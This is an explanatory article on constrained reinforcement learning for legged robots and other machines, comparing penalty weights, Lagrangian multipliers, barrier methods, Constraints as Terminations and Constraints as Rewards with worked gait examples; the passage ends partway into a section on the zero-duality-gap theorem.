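# Constrained reinforcement learning in real robots and autonomous driving

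## How a controller is trained with limits instead of penalties

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score called the reward for each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total reward. The trained controller is called the policy. In robotics, it is usually a neural network that reads the sensors and chooses an action many times a second. Engineers use reinforcement learning to make legged robots walk, to move robot arms and to drive vehicles.

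Some behaviour is unwanted even when it helps with the task, such as a motor running above its rated torque, a knee hitting the ground, or a car drifting out of its lane. Engineers usually discourage it with a penalty term, which subtracts from the reward at a rate they choose and then adjust over many training runs until the robot moves acceptably. This process is called reward engineering. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer instead sets a limit on how much of the unwanted behaviour is allowed, and the training program searches for the policy with the highest reward within that limit.

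### Training in simulation

A real robot would soon break if it learned by falling over, so most of the falls happen in a physics simulator, which can also train many copies of the robot at once. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) ran thousands of copies in parallel on a single graphics card and produced walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes.

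Each simulated copy of the robot receives a command, such as to walk forward at a certain speed. The policy reads the joint angles, joint speeds and tilt of the body, and outputs a target position for every joint. The simulator calculates where the robot ends up, and the reward function scores the result. After each batch of steps, the training program slightly changes the network's parameters so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid, to walk using little energy. BRUCE's policy sets new targets 100 times a second, and a much simpler controller turns them into motor torques 1,000 times a second. Training used 8,192 simulated copies and typically settled after about four hours.

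Running the trained policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. No simulator matches the world exactly, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. The most common defence is domain randomisation, in which the engineer varies the physics across copies of the simulation so that the policy gains little from exploiting any one set of errors. For BRUCE, floor friction ranged from 0.1 to 2.0, motor strength varied by 10% either way, commands arrived up to 10 milliseconds late, and the 4.8-kilogram robot's mass shifted by up to half a kilogram. A policy that works across these variations has a fair chance of working on the real robot, whose true values nobody knows exactly. If it fails, the engineer corrects the simulator and trains again.

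### Why reward weights have no physical units

The reward at each step is normally a weighted sum,

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

with positive weights on what the engineer wants and negative ones on the penalty terms. Humanoid rewards often have more than twenty terms, according to Seo and colleagues, who argue for fewer than ten. BRUCE's has twelve. Matching the commanded forward speed carries a weight of 1.2, a collision between the robot's own limbs −1.0, contact force on the feet beyond 50 newtons −0.01, and jerky actions −0.002. (This is a robot trained with constraints, too: energy use and left-right symmetry have limits, and the twelve terms are what remained in the reward.)

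The −0.01 weight alone does not determine how hard BRUCE's feet will land. The force also depends on the other eleven weights, the terrain, and how much walking speed the robot gains by landing hard. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) write in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* that reward weights "carry no physical units". A weight could be expressed in "reward points per newton", but no instrument on a robot measures reward points. In *Position*, a general argument for constraints in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that the problem arises because a weight sets the exchange rate between the task and the unwanted quantity, and only indirectly affects the level of that quantity.

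A limit directly sets how much of a quantity is allowed. Panchal and colleagues limit torque to 4 newton-metres in their humanoid's arm joints and 20 in its leg and waist joints. An engineer can check the 20 newton-metre limit against a motor's data sheet, but has no such reference for the reward weight of −0.2 that the same training set-up gives foot slip. Some limits don't have to be chosen by hand. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, a study of seven legged robots, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) point out that a program can read the permitted joint angles, speeds and torques from the file that describes the robot to the simulator. Panchal and colleagues did have to choose their torque limits, which they based on measurements of an existing walking policy before tightening those for the arms.

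### The constrained problem

The formal statement of all this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step $t$ the robot is in some state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It earns a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ and incurs one or more costs $C_k(s_t, a_t)$, a cost being a signal that measures one unwanted quantity. For a policy $\pi$, the expected totals are

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\right]$$

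for the reward and

$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[C_k(s_0, a_0) + \gamma C_k(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 C_k(s_2, a_2) + \dots\right]$$

for each cost.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less and keeps the sums finite. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting positions, over the policy's own randomness and over the physics. The task is then to find the policy that

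$$\text{maximises } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every } k,$$

where $d_k$ is the cost limit.

Engineers do not think in discounted totals. They think in steps: no more than 2% of them above the rated torque, for instance. The conversion is short. If the expected cost of every step is exactly $D$, the discounted total is $D + \gamma D + \gamma^2 D + \dots$, a geometric series that adds up to $D/(1-\gamma)$. So a limit of $D$ per step becomes a budget of

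$$d = \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 2% limit becomes a budget of 2.

The two requirements differ slightly. A policy that incurs no cost for its first 100 steps still has its whole budget left. Each later step counts for at most 37% of its full cost, so the policy could then break the torque limit on nearly 5.5% of the remaining steps. Kim and colleagues mostly avoid this in practice because they estimate the total from the average cost over all sampled steps, both early and late.

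### What a limit can be a limit on

Everything so far limits an expected total. What that means for the robot depends on the cost.

If the cost is 1 on any step where an event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of the event, so a limit on the average cost is a limit on that probability. Kim and colleagues use such costs for joint angles, speeds and torques, and for contact between the ground and anything other than a foot. They set small positive limits on these probabilities rather than zero, because a policy that explores by acting partly at random can hardly avoid the events entirely. They also divide the cost among the joints. On a robot with twelve joints, one joint permanently above its torque limit therefore gives an average cost of one twelfth, about 8%, even though the robot is always in violation. The violation rate, the share of time steps on which a machine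 exceeds a limit, can therefore differ twelvefold for the same motion, depending on whether it counts a violation by any joint or averages over the joints.

The cost can also be a physical quantity, with the limit applied to its average. This suits quantities that cannot always be zero. A foot will sometimes slide on slippery ground, so Kim and colleagues cap the average speed of the feet while they touch the ground. For BRUCE, Huang and colleagues set the energy limit at 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking at a tenth of a metre per second, an average of 2.5 watts. The robot can briefly use much more power than that if it uses less at other times and keeps the average within the limit.

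The strictest kind of limit applies at every time step, with no averaging. Panchal and colleagues state that each constrained quantity must stay at or below its limit at all times, but their training strongly discourages violations without ruling them out. A simulated robot that comes near a limit or crosses it faces a rising risk that the episode will end immediately, which would make it lose all the reward it could have earned later. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the strict requirement as the cost staying within its limit at each step with probability 1. They connect it with control barrier functions, a tool from control theory for keeping a system inside a safe region.

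Limits on probability can also be ambiguous. "A 1% chance of a collision" may mean 1% at each step or 1% over a whole run, and in a run of 1,000 steps the first reading allows an average of ten steps in collision. According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability that a bad event happens at all during a run is at most the expected number of steps on which it happens. To guarantee a collision probability of at most 1% per run using this bound, the engineer has to reduce the expected number of steps in collision to 0.01 per run, or one step in 100,000.

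*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds that step into the cost. For a run that passes through $T+1$ states and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, each unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the probability of ever leaving the safe region at or below $\delta$. The method is somewhat conservative because the cumulative limit also rules out many policies with an acceptable chance of failure, such as one that rarely leaves the safe region but stays outside for a long time when it does.

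### The penalty that adjusts itself

To train under a limit, the most direct method turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the training program set the rate. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the number of reward points deducted per unit of cost above the limit. Training alternates between two moves. The program first improves the policy for the current multipliers, exactly as it would with ordinary penalty terms. It then updates each multiplier by

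$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \beta \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right)\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. While the policy exceeds its limit the bracket is positive and the penalty grows. Once the policy has room to spare the penalty shrinks, and it never falls below zero, so staying under the limit earns no bonus. (Readers who look up the rule in *ECO* will find a minus sign before $\beta$. That is a slip, since it would relax the penalty just when the robot overspends.)

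If the step size $\beta$ is zero, the multiplier never changes and the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues emphasize this, with some reason, because the two methods share nearly all their machinery and need about the same computation per training run. Someone still has to choose $\beta$, but it seems easier to choose than a penalty weight. In a small classification task where the average prediction had to reach 70%, they tried the same 20 values first as penalty weights and then as step sizes. None of the penalty weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that works. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit.

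The Lagrangian is one of several methods that address the problem above. Teams working on robots have also used methods that build a barrier near the limit or cut episodes short.

### Two gaits and a torque limit

A small example shows how penalties and limits differ. A robot has two gaits. The fast gait earns a reward of 10 and puts at least one joint above its torque limit on 5% of time steps. The slow gait earns 8 and does so on 1%.

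With a penalty of $w$ points per percentage point of violation, the fast gait scores $10 - 5w$ and the slow one scores $8 - w$. They tie at $w = 0.5$, and the fast gait scores higher below that value and the slow one above it.

Suppose the engineer wants a violation rate of at most 2%. No single gait has a rate of exactly 2%, but the robot can switch between them. If it spends a share $q$ of its time in the fast gait and the rest in the slow one, the violation rate is $5q + (1-q)$ per cent, which equals 2 when $q$ is a quarter. The reward is then $\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac34 \times 8 = 8.5$, half a point more than for walking slowly all the time.

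| Policy | Reward | Steps over the torque limit | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 10 | 5% | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Slow gait | 8 | 1% | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Fast gait a quarter of the time | 8.5 | 2% | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The mixture is the best policy within the limit, but no penalty weight makes it score higher than every other policy. At a weight of exactly 0.5, both pure gaits and every mixture score 7.5 points, including the mixtures that break the 2% limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that even someone who knew the ideal multiplier in advance could not fix it as a penalty weight and expect to get the right policy.

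The changing multiplier finds the right proportions indirectly. It starts at zero, where the fast gait scores best. That gait is three points over the limit, so each update raises the multiplier by three steps. Once the multiplier passes 0.5, the slow gait scores best, and each update lowers the multiplier by one step. The multiplier ends up hovering around 0.5, with three slow rounds for every fast one. Averaged over training, this is the right mixture, but the policy saved at the end is whichever gait came last.

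Real robots also have gaits in between, but this helps less than one might hope. Ramirez and colleagues construct a problem with a continuous range of solutions where penalties still produce only the extremes. Every penalty weight below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 gives the one that goes furthest beyond what the limit requires. The plain multiplier update also fails to settle on a solution to this problem, but a damped version found the correct one at every limit they tried.

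The example also shows what it means for a weight to lack units. If the engineer doubles all the rewards, to 20 and 16, the tipping point moves from 0.5 to 1, so the same weight may now select a different gait. The 2% limit still gives the same mix of one quarter fast gait and three quarters slow.

None of this keeps the robot below its torque limit at any particular moment. A policy that acts 100 times a second and meets the 2% limit exactly exceeds the torque limit on an average of two steps per second, or 7,200 an hour. The cost only counts breaches, so a joint slightly over the limit adds as much to it as a joint 50% over. The timing of the breaches doesn't matter either. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with a single limit on a long-run average, a fixed rotation between simple policies is enough for the best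 result, so the robot could alternate between gaits on a timetable. It could also pick a gait each morning by tossing a weighted coin and keep to it all day. The expected violation rate is 2% either way, but with the coin toss one robot in four spends its day at 5%.

### What the evidence has to settle

It is unclear whether limits save engineering work. A limit in newton-metres is easier to understand than a weight of −0.01, but engineers still have to choose it, and BRUCE's twelve reward terms remained when two quantities became constraints. A physical machine may also break the limits that its policy learned to keep in simulation, because the expectation in the CMDP is an average over simulated robots and a real robot is a different system. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it in use, but argue that penalties offer no better protection.

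Roboticists hold three main views on whether to use constraints or penalties. The first is that constraints should replace most reward terms, leaving a short reward for the task itself. The second is that well-tuned rewards are enough and constraints add complexity for little benefit. The third is that neither approach is sufficient, because keeping an average within a limit during training cannot rule out a single violation that burns out a motor or causes a car to hit a pedestrian. Supporters of this view say the limit needs run-time enforcement, a mechanism outside the policy that changes or blocks its actions while the machine operates.

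## The view that constraints should replace most reward terms

Roboticists at three laboratories have argued for this view in most detail, and each group built a training method based on it. Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, use a mathematical barrier to keep the policy within its limits. *CaT*, by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) at the Toulouse robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS, makes a simulated robot risk losing future reward whenever it breaks a limit. *Constraints as Rewards*, by Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) at Sony, removes the reward altogether and describes the whole task as a list of limits.

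All three groups complain about having to tune rewards. Rewards for walking robots often have more than ten terms, and Kim and colleagues write that tuning them often takes several months. Ishihara and colleagues suspect that published papers leave out much of the trial and error, and they argue that success depends too heavily on the reward designer's skill.

### The argument from physical units

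Kim and colleagues start from ordinary numerical optimisation, where engineers write the properties a solution must have as constraints and reserve the objective for whatever should be as large or as small as possible. Engineers who control robots with explicit physical models routinely work this way. Reinforcement learning is also numerical optimisation, but most of its users put everything into the objective.

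Because constraints are expressed in physical units, an engineer can set their limits directly from the desired behaviour. If a robot should lift its feet at least 10 centimetres, the limit on foot clearance is 0.1 metres. With a reward term, the engineer has to find a weight by trial and error. Chane-Sane and colleagues object to this search for torque and joint speed because the hardware already determines the limits.

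The same reasoning suggests that limits should carry over between robots. A heavier robot needs more torque, so a torque penalty with an unchanged weight reduces its reward more and changes how it walks. A rule that diagonal pairs of legs should touch the ground together means the same thing for robots of any size. Kim and colleagues report that they moved their set-up between seven robots by retuning a single reward coefficient and some of the limits.

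Constraints should also need less balancing against each other than penalty terms do. A penalty term influences the policy even when the robot is well within its limits, whereas a constraint that the policy meets comfortably has almost no effect. The engineer can therefore leave a constraint in place on a robot that doesn't need it.

This argument works better for motor limits than for movement style. In the KAIST experiments, only the limits on joint speed and torque came automatically from the robot's description file. Kim and colleagues chose the limits on foot slip and unwanted body motion after looking at training logs. They also let the feet depart from the planned gait 25% of the time, a figure that does not come from any data sheet.

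### KAIST's barrier method

Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms: following the commanded velocity, using little torque, and changing the joint targets smoothly. Eleven constraints cover the rest. The table gives their limits and the levels the trained policy reached in simulation for Raibo, the laboratory's four-legged reference robot.

| Constrained quantity | Limit | Raibo in simulation |
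|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range, averaged over joints | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Joint speed out of range, averaged over joints | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Joint torque out of range, averaged over joints | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Contact on any part except the feet | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Body at the wrong height or too tilted | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Feet out of step with the planned gait | 25% | 16% |
| Bouncing, rolling and pitching of the body | 0.35 | 0.32 |
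| Sliding speed of feet on the ground | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Peak height of a swinging foot | at least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Average height of the highest foot | at most 11 cm | 9 cm |
| Difference between left and right actions | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The training method adapts an existing algorithm, interior-point policy optimisation. In place of a separate penalty for each violation, it adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

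$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\left(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\right).$$

The bracket is the part of the cost budget that the policy has not used. While plenty remains, the logarithm is nearly flat and the constraint has little effect. As the unused part approaches zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The slope of the barrier is 1 divided by $t$ times the unused budget, so it acts like a penalty weight that rises automatically near the limit. Kim and colleagues set $t$ to 100. A 2.5% limit with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a budget of 2.5, and the slope is then 0.005 when 2 units remain and 0.1 when 0.1 units remain.

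An untrained robot falls over and breaks most of its limits, and a negative number has no logarithm. The original algorithm needs a policy that already meets every constraint. Kim and colleagues avoid this by loosening the limits before each update:

$$d_k^{(i)} = \max\left(d_k,\; J_{C_k}(\pi_i) + \alpha d_k\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.02.$$

If the budget is 2.5 and the current policy has a cost of 40, the temporary limit is 40.05, and the barrier pushes the policy toward lower cost. When the cost reaches 30, the temporary limit drops to 30.05. Once the cost falls below 2.45, the budget of 2.5 becomes the limit.

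Each round of training then runs as follows:

1. The simulated robots collect experience, including the reward and all the costs at every step.
2. The program estimates how much better or worse than average each action was, once for the reward and once for every cost.
3. It recalculates the temporary limits.
4. It updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that tries a step and shortens it if the policy would change too much or leave the temporary limits.
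5. It updates the networks that predict future reward and cost.

Predicting each cost with a separate network could take a lot of computation, so KAIST's version uses a single network with one output per cost. In a test with ten constraints, this cut the number of parameters from 1 million to 0.1 million and the computing time for the predictions from 0.56 to 0.23 seconds. The predictions were slightly less accurate, but the policies earned a similar reward.

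#### How firm the limits are

Under the loosening rule, a policy that is over its limit starts every update with the same small allowance, $\alpha d_k$, however far over it is. The barrier's slope at the start of each update is therefore also the same, $1/(t\alpha d_k)$. If the reward's gradient outweighs the barrier's, the policy can settle outside the limit.

The KAIST sensitivity tests fit this explanation. Raising either $t$ or $\alpha$ tenfold makes the push ten times weaker. The body's bouncing, rolling and pitching reached almost the same level in both tests, 0.45 with the higher $t$ and 0.44 with the higher $\alpha$, above the limit of 0.35. Lowering $t$ tenfold kept the robot well inside every limit, but the robot followed its velocity commands less closely. Engineers still have to balance staying within the limits against following commands, though Kim and colleagues used the same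 pair of values for all seven robots.

Averaging over twelve joints loosens the limits further, because a 2.5% limit would allow one joint to be out of range 30% of the time if the others never were.

The constraints apply only when training a "teacher" policy, which uses information available only in a simulator, such as the friction of the ground. A "student" network, which has only the robot's own sensors, then learns to copy the teacher's actions, and the student is what runs on the robot. Its training objective contains no constraints, so it satisfies them only as well as it imitates the teacher.

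#### Comparison with older constrained algorithms

Kim and colleagues compared their method in simulation with two others, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates an update direction that satisfies a linear approximation of every constraint. CPO's computing time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, while their own method's barely changed.

Penalized proximal policy optimisation, or P3O, was as fast. It penalizes a cost only while that cost is over its limit. P3O policies finished almost exactly at several limits, with joint angles out of range 2.5% of the time instead of 1.5%, and sometimes went over. The best policy in a CMDP often uses the whole budget, but doing so brought no benefit here. The P3O policy had a lower reward (−0.271 against −0.242) and a slightly lower score for crossing varied terrain (0.78 against 0.81). Kim and colleagues attribute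 the difference to the barrier, which keeps discouraging foot slip and extreme joint angles after the robot has met the limit.

### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane and colleagues object to the extra prediction networks and extra objective terms in methods like KAIST's. Their alternative, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), adapts the way ordinary training code already ends an episode. When a simulated robot falls, the program usually marks the episode as finished and counts no reward after that moment. CaT replaces this yes-or-no mark with a probability that depends on how badly the robot has broken a limit.

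At each step, let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which constraint $i$ is over its limit, or zero if it is not. The probability of termination is

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation of that constraint in recent batches of training data. Dividing each violation by its scale removes the units, so violations in newton-metres and radians per second can be compared. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that the constraint can cause.

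CaT's test robot was Solo-12, a light quadruped with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres per joint. If a knee reaches 3.5 newton-metres when the largest recent violation is 2 newton-metres over the limit, the ratio of the two violations is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If $p_i^{\max}$ is also 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.0625, and the robot loses 6.25% of its reward for this step and every later step. After ten such steps in a row, it has lost nearly half of all future reward. Later in training, when the worst violations have shrunk to 0.5 newton-metres, the same excess gives a $\delta$ of 0.25, so the penalty for a given violation rises automatically as the robot improves.

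The simulated robot keeps walking rather than stopping, with its remaining reward scaled down, so it can still learn how to get back within the limit. The rewards must not be negative, because if its expected future reward were negative, cutting that future short would increase its total reward.

Chane-Sane and colleagues sort the constraints into two groups. Hard constraints have a $p_i^{\max}$ of 1 throughout, and cover collisions of the knees or body and excessive force on the feet. For soft constraints, which include torque, the value rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore more freely before the constraints tighten. There are more than 60 constraint terms because every joint has its own. The formula takes the largest termination probability instead of the sum, so the probabilities don't accumulate as constraints are added. If a robot is already breaking one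 limit badly, breaking another slightly doesn't raise its termination probability.

CaT changes a few lines of the training code for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in robot learning. After collecting a batch of experience, the program calculates $\delta$ for every step, multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$, and stores $\delta$ in place of the finished-episode flag. The rest of PPO is unchanged. Training a policy for flat ground took an hour on one graphics card.

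#### Tests against stricter and more complex methods

The gradual probability was essential. The robot earned no reward when Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard, or when they let even the smallest violation cut off all future reward. An untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so under either rule it probably never receives a useful signal.

Chane-Sane and colleagues also compared CaT with N-P3O, their own reproduction of P3O with techniques from Kim and colleagues and another group. Over four training runs on flat simulated ground, the CaT policies had at least one joint over the torque limit 0.5% of the time, against 8% for N-P3O. CaT's average reward was also higher, at 683 against 593. The two set-ups differed, though. N-P3O had trouble learning with the full set of constraints, so they grouped similar ones and turned two of the gait constraints back into rewards.

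#### When one scale has to serve two situations

A running average of the worst violation can also hide a small violation that matters. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this when they used CaT for a simulated spacecraft that catches tumbling debris with two arms. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping the debris, but it has to approach at about 0.1, which exceeds that limit by 0.09 in every batch.

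The scale therefore settles near 0.09. A drift of 0.01 over the limit during the grip, enough to threaten the grasp, gives a ratio of only 0.11. With a $p_i^{\max}$ of 0.25, the termination probability is about 0.03, which barely discourages the drift. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split the constraint into a loose limit of 0.08 metres per second that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The same drift then gives a probability of about 0.5. The new scale increases the probability by a factor of nine, and raising $p_i^{\max}$ to 0.5 doubles it.

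The problem is easy to fix once found, but finding it takes the kind of diagnosis that constraints are supposed to make unnecessary. The spacecraft also kept twelve weighted reward terms alongside its eleven constraints.

### What CaT optimises

Unlike a CMDP, which gives each cost a budget, CaT has no budgets. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) identified the problem that methods of this type solve instead. Their experiments use a different formula from CaT's for the termination probability, but the theory covers any formula that depends only on the current state and action.

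Picture a weighted coin that the program tosses at every step. With probability $1-\delta$ the robot "survives", and otherwise it loses its claim to all further reward, although it keeps moving. Let $B_t$ be 1 if the robot has survived every toss up to step $t$, and 0 if not. Now choose a random moment $T$, where step $t$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so that early steps are likelier, just as discounting makes them count for more. The constrained problem is to

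$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[B_T\, r(s_T, a_T)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(B_T = 1) \ge \rho.$$

In words, the robot should earn as much reward as possible at a random moment, with the reward counting only if it has survived until then, and its chance of surviving should be at least $\rho$. All the robot's limits are combined in this one survival probability, so the problem needs only one Lagrange multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the multiplier acts as a constant bonus added to the reward at every step. Enforcing a particular $\rho$ would require adjusting the bonus during training. CaT doesn't do this, so the survival probability depends on the rewards and the values of $p_i^{\max}$.

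The two gaits from the previous section illustrate this. The fast gait earns 10 points per step and breaks the torque limit on 5% of steps, while the slow gait earns 8 and breaks it on 1%. The table gives the total reward CaT would assign to each gait, assuming a discount factor of 0.99 and that every violation carries the full $p^{\max}$.

| Setting | Fast gait | Slow gait | Preferred gait |
|---|---|---|---|
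| $p^{\max}$ = 0.05 | 800 | 762 | Fast |
| $p^{\max}$ = 0.25 | 441 | 640 | Slow |
| $p^{\max}$ = 0.05, with 10 points added to every reward | 1,599 | 1,714 | Slow |

The preference switches from fast to slow when $p^{\max}$ is about 0.066. No value of $p^{\max}$ makes the mixture of gaits that breaks the limit on exactly 2% of steps the only best choice, which was also true of fixed penalty weights. CaT does improve on fixed weights in one respect. It takes away a fraction of the reward instead of a fixed number of points, so doubling both rewards would double every total and leave the preference unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning without early endings, adding the same bonus at every step doesn't change which policy is best, but under CaT it makes survival more valuable and tightens every constraint at once. An engineer who adds an offset to keep rewards positive therefore also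 changes how strictly the constraints are enforced.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that a policy with a fixed survival probability can have an arbitrarily high expected cost. Their argument rests on cases such as a policy with a 10% chance of committing one violation so large that termination is nearly certain. If that violation becomes ten times larger, the survival probability stays at about 90% while the expected cost grows tenfold. They also point out that enforcing a true budget requires keeping track of past costs, because whether a robot can incur one more unit depends on how much it has already used. A termination probability calculated from the current state and action doesn't include that information.

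Chane-Sane and colleagues dropped the budget because they wanted the robot to avoid violations at each step. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues explain the reason using a spacecraft that makes contact with debris. Under a budget, the spacecraft could hit the debris too hard and make up for it with gentle handling afterwards, but by then the debris may have broken. A budget is better suited to energy use, since the humanoid BRUCE could make up for a burst of power by using less later.

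Milosevic and colleagues ran tests on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that limits the average total cost of an episode to 25. After a million steps, their two survival-based algorithms met the limit on six and five of the tasks, and CPO met it on six. None of the tested algorithms met it on the CarButton task, where the two survival-based algorithms reached costs above 300 and CPO reached 41 but earned practically no reward. Survival weighting also does not forbid any action outright. A bad action reduces the robot's future reward in training, but the trained policy can still take it.

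### Constraints as Rewards

Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version of CaT in which following the commanded speed was itself a constraint. Ishihara and colleagues take that idea to its conclusion in Constraints as Rewards, or CaR. They set the reward to zero in the Lagrangian from the previous section, which leaves

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \sum_m \lambda_m\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t g_m(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad \lambda_m \ge 0.$$

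Here $g_m$ is the room left under a limit, positive when the robot is within the limit and negative when the robot exceeds it. If the multipliers are fixed, this is an ordinary weighted reward with $\lambda_m$ as the weights. But here the training program chooses the weights, using the same kind of multiplier update as before.

The task was to make Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs on wheels, stand up from an arbitrary starting pose. Ishihara and colleagues described it with five kinds of constraint:

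- At the final step, each leg's hip angle and knee extension must be within 0.001 radians and 0.001 metres of the upright pose. This makes twelve constraints.
- The robot must never fall over.
- Its body must never touch the floor.
- No hip may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- At the final step, the body must be level.

The constraints on falling, floor contact and hip speed apply throughout the movement, while those on the robot's pose and on keeping its body level apply only at the last step. An earlier approach to standing up penalised the pose at every step, but Ishihara and colleagues see no reason to restrict it before the end. Their general templates limit either a probability or an average value, at one chosen moment or over the whole episode.

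#### How the weights moved

The multiplier for the falling constraint settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multipliers for final pose, body contact and hip speed kept climbing. The multiplier for keeping the body level rose until the middle of training and then dropped, which let the remaining constraints count for more.

The formulas explain part of this pattern. For body contact, $g_m$ is −1 when the body touches the floor and 0 otherwise. It is never positive, so the update can only raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged. The same is true for falling and hip speed. The level-body constraint allows an error of 0.01, and the robot's error eventually fell to about a tenth of that, so the update could lower the multiplier. A constraint that allows no violations therefore creates a weight that never goes down.

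Even with automatic weights, the constraints still conflicted. In simulation, adding the hip-speed limit reduced the fastest hip movement from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, but contact between the body and the floor rose from 0.1% to 1.0%. With all five kinds of constraint in place, contact was still 0.6%, although the limit was zero. Ishihara and colleagues concede that satisfying every constraint perfectly is hard, but consider the average performance reasonable. The policy later got the real robot to stand up.

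A more basic restriction, which Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge, is that CaR requires the engineer to say when the task is done well enough. This is possible for "stand upright to within a milliradian" but not for "walk as fast as possible". With no reward, every policy that meets all the limits is equally good, so training does not push a robot that meets a minimum speed of one metre per second to reach two. For tasks like this, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward, which is similar to KAIST's arrangement.

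#### Why PPO-Lagrangian and CaT failed at Sony

Ishihara and colleagues trained the robot with their own algorithm, QRSAC-Lagrangian, which extends a method from a program that beat champion players of the racing game *Gran Turismo*. It predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action, whereas most algorithms predict only the average future reward. They expected this to help because the prediction target changes with the multipliers. SAC-Lagrangian, which differs only in lacking this feature, reached a similar final performance more slowly. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds multipliers to ordinary PPO, failed to learn the task, and so did CaT.

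A smaller experiment with a simulated pendulum suggests the cause. PPO-Lagrangian and CaT both failed when the program checked the pendulum's angle only at the last step, while the two SAC-based algorithms learned both with that check and with a check at every step. CaT's failure makes sense because it penalizes violations only by reducing future reward, and no future reward remains at the last step.

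The amount of training data may also have played a part. The Sony team used a single simulated robot for a million iterations, whereas Chane-Sane and colleagues used 4,096 simulated robots to collect nearly 200 million steps when they trained CaT for flat ground. A small supply of data favours the SAC-based algorithms because they store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, while PPO discards its data after each update.

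CaT therefore won clearly in the Toulouse comparison and failed in Sony's, and in all three groups' comparisons the best algorithm was the group's own. The results are good evidence that each method can learn the task its makers designed it for, but much weaker evidence about which method an engineer with a different robot should choose.

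## The view that well-tuned rewards are enough

Those comparisons are between constrained algorithms. A more basic objection is that, for almost any constrained problem, some set of penalty weights gives the constrained solution the highest possible score. Constrained training would then automate the search for weights that an engineer could also find by hand. Most of the support for this view comes from practice, since many of the most capable walking robots still learn from weighted penalties, but a theorem also supports it.

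### Why a limit can be turned into a weight

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, although they favour constraints. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward and each expected cost depend only on these shares. For any two policies, there is a policy that matches any given weighted average of their shares.

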